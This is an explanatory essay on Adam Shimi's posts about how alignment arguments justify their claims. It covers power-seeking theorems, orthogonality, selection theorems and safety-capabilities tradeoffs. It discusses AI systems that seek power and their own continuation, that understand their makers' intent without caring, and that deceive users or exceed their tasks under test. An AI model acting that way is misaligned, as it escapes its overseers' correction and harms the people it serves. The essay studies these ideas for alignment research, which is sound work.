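# Adam Shimi's Epistemic Strategies Posts: How Alignment Arguments Justify Their Claims

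## What is an epistemic strategy, and why did Shimi want alignment researchers to state theirs?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Much of the research on it looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at human level or beyond, and in 2021 nobody had one to experiment on. Some researchers ran tests on the models of the day. Others did conceptual alignment research, which proceeds by argument, definition and theory. Adam Shimi, who had studied engineering in Toulouse and written a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing, asked how either kind of work could produce knowledge about machines that did not exist. He took up the question in five posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and argue, and collected them as *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*:

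- *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (11 October 2021) makes the general argument.
- *Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems* (18 October) covers John Wentworth's programme for working out what properties agents will have if some pressure selects them.
- *Epistemic Strategies of Safety-Capabilities Tradeoffs* (22 October) covers Steve Byrnes's case that every alignment proposal trades some usefulness for safety.
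- *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (5 December) covers the expertise that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, relies on.
- *Redwood's Technique-Focused Epistemic Strategy* (later in December) covers the small-scale experiments of the research group Redwood Research.

An epistemic strategy, in Shimi's usage, is a way of producing knowledge that a piece of research relies on, whether or not its author says so. He explains the term with a comparison from programming. Think of a post or paper as a program whose output is knowledge about alignment. The epistemic strategy is then the algorithm underneath or, more abstractly, the design pattern, a reusable template that programmers apply to a recurring problem. His example from natural science has four steps:

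1. Look at the data.
2. Find a good explanation for them.
3. Use the explanation to predict something new.
4. Collect new data to check the prediction.

Once the steps are written down, a reader can ask how the researcher carries out each one and what would make it fail. A bad explanation at step 2 should fail at step 4, so a researcher who can never reach step 4 needs some other reason to trust step 2.

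### Why science and engineering lose their guarantees

Alignment researchers cannot reach step 4, at least for the systems that worry them most. Shimi opens *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* by asking the reader to imagine curing a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no drug to test.

Shimi takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the view that science works by framing ideas so that observations can count for or against them. These observations can be very indirect. Astronomers infer black holes from gravitational waves and from the light of matter falling in, and historians of Rome check texts against archaeology. But both rely on traces left by what they study, and a future AGI has left none. Experiments on present models give data only about those models, so applying the results to AGI requires a further argument, by analogy or induction, that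 the experiments don't supply.

Shimi describes engineering as relying on tinkering. Engineers build the best thing they can think of, see how it fails, fix it and try again. Alignment researchers can do this with toy versions of the problem, but they cannot test a solution on the real one. AGI might also be dangerous enough that its developers get only one attempt.

Shimi concludes that strategies from science and engineering are not automatically better than others for alignment, and that researchers should use every strategy they can. They should also state and examine the strategies they use, including scientific ones. His *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists the assumptions that make alignment unusual.

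Shimi says explicitly that experiments on current machine learning can still be useful. An earlier draft had suggested that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment, and he rejects that reading. He argues that researchers in most fields can use scientific and engineering methods without thinking about why they work, but that this is no longer safe in alignment. He thinks the machine-learning work that helps tends to come from people who understand this. He also doesn't consider alignment unique, since many sciences use stranger methods than the textbook four steps.

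According to Shimi, leaving epistemic strategies unstated causes problems for engineers, critics and newcomers. Engineers assume that any experimental work must be helping, and may end up only making systems more capable. Some critics dismiss forum arguments for being informal, and others dismiss experiments just because they use today's models, without engaging with the argument itself. Newcomers learn the vocabulary but then have trouble contributing. Shimi bases these claims on his own experience of the field, not on a survey or count.

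One reader, an independent safety researcher, objected that Shimi had described engineering badly. Modern engineers design bridges by calculation, using applied mathematics and materials science, and the reader wanted alignment researchers to do likewise with formal methods. They would write down mathematically what a program must do, then develop the program and the proof of its correctness together. Shimi replied that people built bridges by trial for thousands of years before they had the science to calculate with, so this kind of engineering is even further out of reach for alignment researchers. He had trained in formal methods himself and thought them far too slow and weak for the job. Researchers had needed two years to verify CompCert, a compiler for most of the C programming language, and a compiler at least has a specification. He thought writing one for alignment would be about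 as hard as proving that P does not equal NP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

The reader answered that nobody needs to specify all of human values at once. Researchers can define single safety properties, such as an agent's willingness to let people interrupt it, and the reader listed a dozen or so papers that do. This is a fair reply to the demand for a complete specification, but those papers mostly abstract away from any particular learning algorithm, and the reader granted that useful proofs about deep neural networks still needed a breakthrough. Proving that an idealised agent has a property doesn't show that a trained network has it, so the gap Shimi describes reappears between the two.

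### Convergent subgoals and smoothed analysis

Shimi then takes three well-known alignment arguments and explains each through a method from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need to do it. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Shimi reads this as a claim that such aims help with nearly all goals in the space of possible goals. But nobody knows how developers will pick goals from that space in practice.

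Complexity theorists have lived with a similar ignorance. They usually measure an algorithm by its worst case, because they seldom know which inputs turn up in real use. By that measure the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, is hopeless: on some inputs its running time grows exponentially. In practice it is fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng resolved the conflict with smoothed analysis. For each input x, they average the running time T over a little random noise g, and only then look for the worst x:

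smoothed cost = max over x of E[ T(x + g) ]

If the inputs that slow the algorithm down are isolated among fast ones, adding noise to a slow input nearly always turns it into a fast one, so the smoothed running time stays low. We can calculate this without knowing which inputs are common.

Shimi sees the same shape in the best-known formal version of Bostrom's thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. They take any reward function and consider every version of it that results from shuffling which state carries which reward. In environments with certain symmetries, they prove, at least half of those versions make it optimal to keep options open. As in smoothed analysis, the result holds for every starting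 point, averaged over disturbances of it. Goals that give no reason to seek power are the spikes. (Confusingly, here the spikes are what people want to land on.)

A small invented example shows the mechanism. An agent can go to end state A and stay there, or enter a corridor from which it can reach end state B or end state C. It cares only about where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can fall on the three end states in six ways:

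| A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | corridor |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | corridor |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

The corridor is the better choice in four cases out of six because it leads to more places where the 3 might be. With n end states beyond the corridor, the fraction is n out of n + 1. The original theorems guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised that guarantee to three quarters in one of the original toy environments, and suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

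The corridor also has more power in the technical sense that Turner and colleagues give the word. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, A has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

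Shimi drew two possible objections from the landscape picture. A critic could argue that developers aim for the spikes when they choose goals, and so hit them far more often than they would by chance. Or the critic could argue that real goals come from a smaller space in which the spikes are broader. Against Turner's version, this second objection would mean allowing only small permutations of the rewards instead of all of them.

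In the example, suppose only B and C may swap rewards. An assignment that puts the 3 on A still favours A after every permitted swap, so the four-to-two majority disappears. The result then depends on which goal the developers started with, but the theorem was supposed to hold without our knowing that. The analogy with Spielman and Teng is also imperfect. Their noise is small, so any spike it removes must be narrow. Turner's shuffles can move any reward anywhere, so his theorem shows that the exceptions are a minority, but not that they are narrow. It therefore doesn't support Shimi's further claim that they are intolerant of small perturbations.

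### What Turner has said since

Alex Turner discussed much the same weakness in a follow-up. His argument assumes that if developers might specify one goal, they might equally specify any permutation of it, an assumption he called unrealistic. Real rewards depend on features such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, and most permutations would reward one state and penalise its neighbour for no reason anyone could state. He reworked the theory for rewards built from features, and the tendency held in some toy worlds and failed in others. In one failure, going left leads to negative coordinates and going right to positive ones, so a reward with negative weights on both coordinates sends the agent left even if the weights are swapped. Turner's overall judgement was that people's ways of specifying objectives are flexible enough for the results to hold where they matter, but this is an opinion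 about practice that the theorems do not settle.

He came to think another problem was more serious. The original theorems describe optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward, and Turner and colleagues left learned behaviour to future work. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is meant to extend the theory to learned, real-world policies. The paper with Tadepalli does this by replacing optimality with retargetability. A system is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as the weights in the reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many imperfect decision-makers meet that condition, including agents that settle for a good-enough result and, under some modelling assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning.

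Meanwhile Turner had stopped believing that a trained system's reward function is its goal. Reward adjusts the network during training, somewhat as a learning rate does, but this doesn't settle what the network ends up pursuing. According to a footnote added to a later version of the first paper, and copied in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and untrue in others. A critic had once told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because a human optimised for reproduction would be born knowing vast amounts, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. Turner has since written that the critic was right and that ignoring the point was a serious error. He still thinks the theorems say something about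 agents that plan with an internal utility function, and he gives the 2022 paper some chance of applying to realistic training.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. He argues that Turner's theorems do not establish the third and strongest claim, which arguments for catastrophe need.

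Both of Shimi's attacks concern how goals are chosen. Turner's second thoughts and Thorstad's objection concern what a system does once it has a goal, and the comparison with smoothed analysis doesn't prompt readers to examine that behavior. Shimi mentions that the theorems cover optimal policies but doesn't list this as a possible weakness in the argument.

### Goodhart's law and changing values

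Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what you want will tend to stop tracking it once you optimise the measure hard. Shimi's example is a runner who puts on running shoes only to run. Putting on the shoes is a good sign of running until the runner tries to do it as often as possible and spends the day lacing and unlacing them. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that slightly wrong objectives can have very bad results. A common objection is that the law presupposes a fixed true objective, while people's values change, as Shimi's own had over ten years.

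His answer uses the idea of a reduction. Problem B reduces to problem A if any solution to A would give you a solution to B, so if B has no solution, neither does A. For example, someone who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon. Theorists who want an impossibility result therefore prove it for the easiest version of a problem they can find, because the result then also applies to the harder versions. Hitting a fixed target looks easier than hitting a moving one, so if Goodhart's law causes trouble for fixed values, it should cause at least as much for changing ones.

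The weak point is then the comparison of difficulty, which Shimi says people dispute. There is a good reason to accept it: fixed values are a special case of changing values, so a method that works however values change must also work if they don't. But alignment may not require a method that general. If people's values drifted towards whatever an AI system gave them, changing values could be easier to satisfy than fixed ones, though few people would call that success. The reduction lets the two sides argue about relative difficulty, which is a more tractable question than whether true values exist.

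### Orthogonality as a barrier

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that competence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Shimi thinks it makes most sense as a reply to the hope that an AI clever enough to understand what people meant would correct itself and do that. An AI could understand what people meant without caring about it. A system told to maximise paperclips might know that its makers would hate the result and still continue.

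Shimi compares the orthogonality thesis to the barriers around P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Complexity theorists have not settled the question, but they have proved that certain kinds of proof cannot settle it. For example, many proof techniques would still work if every program could consult a magic box in a single step, whatever the box computes. Theorists have constructed one box that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ, so none of these techniques can settle the question. When someone proposes a new proof, experts can immediately ask how it gets around the barriers. Alignment researchers can use the orthogonality thesis in the same way to question any argument that an AI will behave well simply because it is competent.

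To refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that it doesn't stop us from inferring that an AI is aligned because it is competent. Finding exceptions isn't enough. Bostrom himself allows some, since an AI may need a minimum of competence even to hold certain goals. These exceptions make the thesis strictly false in some cases, but they don't justify the inference from competence to alignment.

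The check applies to Thorstad's paper, which argues that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. Insofar as the argument infers conduct from understanding, it hits the barrier. To get past it, Thorstad needs a further premise, that training on human text produces caring as well as understanding. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence for that, because a system that understood the question and did not care could give the same answer. Thorstad also observes that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

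### Is alignment so different from ordinary science?

Adam Shai, then an experimental neuroscientist, was among the first to comment on the opening post. He later moved into AI interpretability and started the research organisation Simplex. Shai doubted that ordinary science was as orderly as the contrast required. He wrote that neuroscientists can probe brains, but are often unsure what to ask or which experiment to run next, and fumble along with philosophy, simple models, thought experiments and a sense of elegance. They too tell stories to connect laboratory tasks to real life, and argue about whether any of this work explains how the brain works.

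Shimi agreed almost entirely. He had meant to say that most sciences use more strategies than predicting and testing, and he hoped to borrow from them. But he maintained that alignment researchers lack direct access to what they study. Alignment, he suggested, is like trying to cure a neurological disease with no human brains available, only those of very old species in the human evolutionary line. A reader with a doctorate in early-universe cosmology offered a closer comparison. Cosmologists also extrapolate far past the point where their knowledge is trustworthy, and in this reader's experience they fell back on personal intuition and seldom tried to work out why their intuitions differed. Together the two comments complicate Shimi's distinction, because alignment shares its lack of direct access with at least one established science, and neuroscientists still have to choose what to investigate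 even though they can study brains directly.

Shai also wondered whether pure mathematics would be a better model than theoretical computer science. Shimi thought it would not because, in his view, pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake and do not check them against the world, whereas theoretical computer scientists work almost as abstractly but want to learn about something real, namely computation. His example was the class P. Theorists wanted to capture the problems that computers can solve in reasonable time, and settled on those solvable in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. Polynomials combine well, so a procedure that solves a few such problems in turn also takes polynomial time. But the definition also admits problems whose polynomials have exponents so large that no computer could ever finish solving them. Theorists accept this,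 Shimi says, because the problems they have managed to place in P have in practice turned out to have fast algorithms, with running times that grow no faster than about the cube of the input size.

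## What does the method find in selection theorems and in the case for safety-capabilities tradeoffs?

In his next two posts, Shimi writes out the steps of particular arguments and lists ways to break each one. He starts with John Wentworth's selection theorems.

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme for understanding agents. Evolution, machine-learning training and market competition all keep some agents and discard others. Wentworth wants theorems about what the survivors will be like in a broad class of environments, for instance whether they have goals or a model of the world. Coherence theorems are among his main examples. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple. After all three trades they have the same apple and three fewer pennies. Roughly,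 an agent that never accepts avoidable losses like this acts as though it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If agents that waste resources tend to be weeded out, we should expect the survivors to act this way.

Shimi finds three parts in any selection theorem:

1. a selection pressure
2. a class of environments in which the pressure operates
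3. a necessary condition that the surviving agents must meet

The selection pressure can be a mechanism or a criterion. A mechanism is a process that does the selecting, such as natural selection or training a network to reduce its error. A criterion is a condition that survivors satisfy, such as never accepting a sure loss, and it doesn't specify what process, if any, enforces it. Theorists who use a criterion also risk choosing one that already contains their conclusion.

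Shimi thought Wentworth's wording made the environments sound like part of the conclusion, when they are an assumption. The proof needs environments varied enough to punish every kind of mistake. If nobody ever offers the third swap, the fruit trader never completes the cycle of trades, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Adding environments therefore makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because the real setting has to contain all that variety. Shimi advises using the smallest class of environments that still makes the proof work.

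### From behaviour to internal design

According to Shimi, existing selection theorems establish only behavioural constraints, which are conclusions about what an agent does or can do. This is because theorists prove them by starting with the condition they want and working backwards to a criterion that only agents meeting the condition satisfy. We then know which criterion would produce such behaviour, but not what evolution or training actually produces.

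Shimi and Wentworth both want structural constraints, which are conclusions about an agent's internal design, such as that it has a separate world model with a known interface. Researchers could then predict more precisely how the system might go wrong. Shimi thinks this would restore some of the guarantees that alignment researchers lose by having no AGI to study, because they would know something about how the technology works before anyone builds it.

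To prove a structural constraint, theorists usually need a mechanism, and they can only expect a probable conclusion, because any selection process may stumble on an odd agent that performs well without the structure. Shimi gives four routes and a way to block each:

| What the theorist shows | How a critic could break it |
|---|---|
| Selection finds agents with the structure more easily | Selection also easily finds many agents without it |
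| Most agents that pass selection have the structure | They are not a majority |
| Agents with the structure are easier to sample | The real set of survivors differs from the one in the proof, and there agents without the structure are easier to sample |
| A particular sampling procedure yields the structure with high probability | Real selection finds different agents, or finds them with different probabilities |

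Shimi's example of the first route comes from Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). Wentworth argues that selection tends to find broad optima, designs that still work after small changes to their parameters. For example, if only one isolated genome is fit, mutation is unlikely to reach it. He also expects broad optima to be modular, with parts that interact through narrow interfaces, because many changes inside one part then don't affect the others. Simulated evolution has produced modular systems when the goals varied in a modular way, but he knew of no general theorem.

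He did offer a calculation. For two parameters, he measured the breadth of a peak by the determinant

f₁₁ f₂₂ − f₁₂²

where f₁₁ and f₂₂ are the curvatures along each parameter and f₁₂ is the interaction between them. Weaker interaction makes the determinant larger, and he took a larger determinant to mean a broader peak. A reader pointed out that it should mean the opposite, since strong curvature makes a peak narrow. Wentworth replied that he had quite plausibly made a sign error and that the argument might be exactly wrong. The reader was right. If both curvatures have size 1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.9 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.19, and the area of near-optimal parameters grows by a factor of about 2.3. By this measure the less modular design is easier to find. The informal argument about changes inside a part may still hold, but it has lost its mathematical support.

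### Applying a theorem to a real system

Using a selection theorem requires checking that the selection it describes really happens. A selection mechanism must match how selection happens in practice, and a selection criterion needs an explanation of what would enforce it. The environments must also fit the theorem. Coherence theorems, for example, require situations that work like bets. In the discussion under *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth and the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that many coherence arguments also assume an agent with no internal state. That assumption excludes people, and Wentworth added that agents trained to play games often have internal state too.

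Then someone has to work out what the proved condition means in the real system. Shimi thinks most applications of theorems go wrong at this step. He had no procedure for checking this step and left the problem open. Wentworth describes a similar difficulty with the bacterium *E. coli*. He would like to claim that it approximately maximises expected utility and that a rock doesn't. But it isn't clear what to count as the bacterium's world model or its utility function, and some choices make the claim trivially true.

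Wentworth thought Shimi's remark about recovering the guarantees of science and engineering was possibly the best one-sentence summary he had seen of why selection theorems would be useful. He also read Shimi's list of ways to break a theorem as a list of experiments. For instance, researchers could use existing systems to check whether a training process often finds agents without the proposed structure.

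### Do capable agents contain world models?

A more recent theorem is a good test of the checklist. Shimi wrote his post almost four years before the theorem appeared, so the verdicts below apply his checks but are not his own.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it is good enough at a wide range of goals. They assume the following:

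- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal here is a sequence of states to reach or actions to take, or a choice between such sequences. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that an observer can estimate every such P just by seeing which actions the agent chooses for different goals, with an error of at most

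√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.75 at n = 2, which is useless, and about 0.075 at n = 101.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a push opens a stuck door with probability 0.3, and the agent will push ten times. It must first choose between aiming for at most r openings and aiming for more than r, and its first action reveals the choice. An optimal agent aims for whichever is more likely. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so at r = 2 it aims for more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at r = 3 it switches to aiming for at most three. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next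 step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The performance requirement is a criterion, so Shimi's first check is whether anything enforces it. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on varied tasks would push agents towards it, but they prove nothing about training. Their own agents didn't meet it in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovery procedure still worked, with an average error that fell roughly as 1/√n, which is encouraging but comes from a very small world.

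Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and its goal will break a fixed success guarantee on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. For certified transitions, their limit on the error shrinks as 1/n when δ is small. In one test at n = 100, the limit was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier formula. In a maze, the agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both were on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were on uncertified ones. The certification procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can show where an agent's knowledge is sound but can't teach investigators about a world they don't already understand.

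The range of goals plays the role of Shimi's class of environments. Goals about exact numbers of door openings are unlikely to come up in ordinary training. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the range of goals, which makes the theorem easier to apply without weakening it. The new proof uses only choices between two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. With the stuck door, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). Those two preferences place the probability of success between 0.276 and 0.318. The number of goals grows only in proportion to n, and the error shrinks as log n / n, which is faster than before.

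Cifuentes also extends the original result to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. The extended result holds even in a world where all states look alike to the agent. This seems absurd, but it happens because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the agent can do no better on the test goals than move at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal in that world and know nothing about it. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a version about predicting observations, for environments that can restart.

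### Does a recoverable model count as structure?

The theorem bears on the step Shimi left open. It is stronger than the older behavioural results in one respect. Coherence theorems let an observer describe an agent as if it had certain beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, so information about the environment must have got into the agent somehow. But their theorem constrains only behaviour, because it depends only on the agent's policy, the rule that maps histories and goals to actions. It applies equally to any two agents with the same policy, even if one is an enormous lookup table. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

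Wentworth would agree that this isn't enough. In a later post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he requires a world model to be a subsystem that interacts with the rest of the agent only through a limited interface. He doesn't count behavioural equivalence, and he rejects any solution that assumes an environment with no hidden state, as the original theorem does. One commenter described an agent that keeps sampling possible world models and improving its plan against them, without ever storing a best one. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as an agent that builds its model first.

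*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates exactly how much information an optimal policy holds about its environment when the agent maximises a single reward. If we initially know nothing about the environment, the number of bits we gain by learning the policy is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions this is about 46 bits, while a full list of real-valued probabilities would take infinitely many. In an informal explainer, the same team argues that this information must have some counterpart inside the agent, but concedes that this is far from showing that the agent has a world model.

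A structural theorem would have to show that selection favours some designs over others that produce the same policy. The commenter who raised the model-sampling agent suggested starting with a proof that the most computationally efficient version must separate modelling from planning. If training favoured efficiency, such a proof would be an example of Shimi's first route.

### Are safety-capabilities tradeoffs inevitable?

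Shimi's other case contains no theorem. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that every plan for safe AGI involves safety-capabilities tradeoffs, choices in which more safety costs some usefulness, speed or power. Byrnes disliked them, because he expected some ambitious or desperate people to choose capability and cause catastrophic accidents. But he thought it a mistake to reject a proposal just for having one. If they all do, we should ask how bad each tradeoff is. He gave four examples:

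- **Testing.** Time, money and computing power spent on tests can't go into the next system.
- **Human oversight.** A system works more slowly if people pause to study it and block plans they don't understand.
- **Resources.** Internet access, money and extra computers make a system more capable, but they also make a failure harder to contain.
- **Norms and laws.** A system that follows them cautiously will pass up some actions that would have turned out very well.

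Shimi first objected that a list of examples is a particularly bad way to show that something is inevitable, since an author can pick convenient ones. On a closer reading, he found a better argument. Byrnes's examples are places where a tradeoff could arise in any proposal, so they apply more widely than four sample proposals would. But Byrnes mostly asserts, without arguing for it, that at least some of these tradeoffs arise in every proposal.

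To supply the missing step, Shimi turned to the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, whose *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* describes how to prove that no algorithm can do a task. Lynch recommends looking for an algorithm and an impossibility proof at the same time. When an algorithm fails, you ask whether the same reason would defeat every algorithm. When the proof gets stuck, the gap may suggest an algorithm that works. She adds that her intuition about which would succeed was wrong about half the time. Shimi couldn't prove anything formally, because nobody had precise definitions of safety and capability, but he could still imagine proposals without a tradeoff, sort them into types and try to rule out each type.

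Shimi reasoned that, in such a proposal, even the people most worried about safety would agree that there was nothing more to do. They might agree because they thought the system hid its faults too well for further checks to help. But then they would say that nobody should build or release it, which is a larger tradeoff. Or they might all be completely certain that the system was safe. Shimi thought this wildly improbable and knew of nobody who expected it soon.

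Shimi suggests that a critic could attack the repaired argument by showing that the examples suit only one kind of proposal, that the two types don't cover every case, or that his reason for dismissing one type fails.

### Safety measures that also help capability

The two types do seem to leave out safety measures that also make a system more useful. People who care about safety and people who care about capability could agree to do more of these. Byrnes answered that some testing helps capability, but past a certain point more testing is a net loss for the developer. Suppose each week of testing loses the developer four units of value through delay, and the first three weeks find faults worth ten, six and three units. A developer interested only in capability stops after two weeks. If a third week would still reduce the risk of an accident, the tradeoff between safety and capability starts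 in that week.

But it might not reduce the risk. Testing could stop improving safety after two weeks even though nobody is certain the system is safe. This is a milder version of Shimi's first type, because only further tests are useless. His reply still works, since people who think a serious risk remains will argue about whether to release the system.

Byrnes's answer also assumes a safety measure that developers can apply to different degrees, such as testing. A choice between two designs may involve no tradeoff, because one may be both safer and more capable, but the developer still has to decide how long to test it. The case for inevitable tradeoffs therefore depends mostly on testing. Even if the argument shows that every proposal involves a tradeoff, that tradeoff could be tiny.

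The tradeoff involved in testing is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer delays a release because tests show that the model deceives its users and goes beyond the tasks they gave it. Those faults would bother customers too, so some of the delay is spent improving the product, and only the rest counts as a tradeoff in Byrnes's sense.

Byrnes calls the cost of safety an "alignment tax". It is zero if safety costs nothing and infinite if people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. He would reject a proposal if an unsafe system could do things that the safe one could never do, however much was spent on it, and if the safe one was also too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, he wrote, the lower the tax the better. The safety researcher Koen Holtman found this too narrow. He argued that governments need safety measures they can force selfish developers to use, so being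 able to check compliance matters more than the developer's costs. Byrnes added the point about checking to his post but kept the one about cost. He replied that more people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, and that no enforcement is perfect.

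## Can the method judge expert intuition and small-scale experiments?

Shimi's last two posts are about researchers who don't set out an argument in steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment proposals based on an understanding of intelligence that he says is very hard to put into words. Redwood Research runs experiments on small language models, hoping to learn how to align much stronger ones.

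### Deep and shallow knowledge

In late 2021 Yudkowsky held several long written debates with other AI researchers and told them they were missing something deep. Shimi reread Yudkowsky's essays to find out what he meant. He found much of the answer in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would bring an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves smarter. Hanson approached the question by extending past trends, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some people extended that curve past the point where AI systems would be designing the chips. Yudkowsky objected that the doubling time probably depends on how fast human engineers think. Once much faster minds do the engineering, he argued, the cause of the trend has changed, and the old rate is little help in predicting the new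 one. He did not object to extending the curve from 2008 to 2015.

Shimi calls a trend without a causal explanation "shallow knowledge." People who know only the trend can't tell whether it will continue after its cause changes, and they may not notice the change. If you have enjoyed a restaurant's dish 20 times without knowing why it is good, you can't tell whether a new cook will spoil it. Yudkowsky relies instead on what Shimi calls "deep knowledge," compressed causal principles that are mainly useful for identifying what cannot work.

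Yudkowsky's usual comparison is with perpetual motion. Anyone who knows thermodynamics can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, though knowing thermodynamics isn't enough to build a good engine. An inventor who explained how the design got around the laws would deserve more attention than one who had never heard of them. Shimi thinks Yudkowsky judges alignment proposals this way. As an example of deep knowledge that most alignment researchers accept, he gives the orthogonality thesis, which he had already interpreted as a barrier. This kind of knowledge also explains why Yudkowsky seldom offers numbers. He thought his understanding could support a conclusion like "progress should speed up here", but not a new doubling time.

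Yudkowsky's main example of where such knowledge comes from is Einstein, who he says found general relativity mostly by thinking about what physical laws are like. For instance, nobody should be able to tell whether they are accelerating or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way. Shimi first took relativity itself to be the deep knowledge, but later decided that the deep knowledge was the set of constraints that let Einstein pick relativity out of so many possible theories.

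A calculation shows why Yudkowsky thinks this narrowing matters so much. Suppose there are a million equally likely candidate laws. To raise one of them to a probability of 10%, the evidence must multiply its odds by about 111,000. Raising it from 10% to 80% takes a further factor of only 36. So before the experiment, a physicist who has good reason to give the right law even a 10% chance already has most of the evidence needed to reach 80%.

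Of course, a researcher can also be confident in a bad principle. Shimi extracts a check with three questions:

1. Which successful hypotheses does the principle compress?
2. Can we rederive them from it without adding special assumptions?
3. Does it rule out much when we apply it to a new problem?

Shimi set out to interpret Yudkowsky, not criticise him. He estimates that about 70% of the post is quotation, and he tried to make Yudkowsky's position as strong as the texts allowed. So he neither lists ways to break it nor applies the check to Yudkowsky's claims about AGI.

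One reader used the distinction to criticize an argument of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that only writes plans is one line of code away from being dangerous, and is therefore liable to be dangerous in many ways. The reader compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone. With a causal model of the gun, you could work out which ways of handling it are deadly, but Yudkowsky's argument included no such model. Another reader answered that a short argument can have deeper ideas behind it. That may be so, but an outsider can't check ideas that are left unstated.

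### What Mercury's orbit did for Einstein

A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had the history wrong. Einstein spent more than a year on a mistaken approach, and he gave it up partly because his calculations did not fit the motion of Mercury. The commenter added that physicists, unlike alignment researchers, have a lot of data without having to collect it. If a theory of gravity implies that objects fall away from each other, a physicist knows at once that something is wrong.

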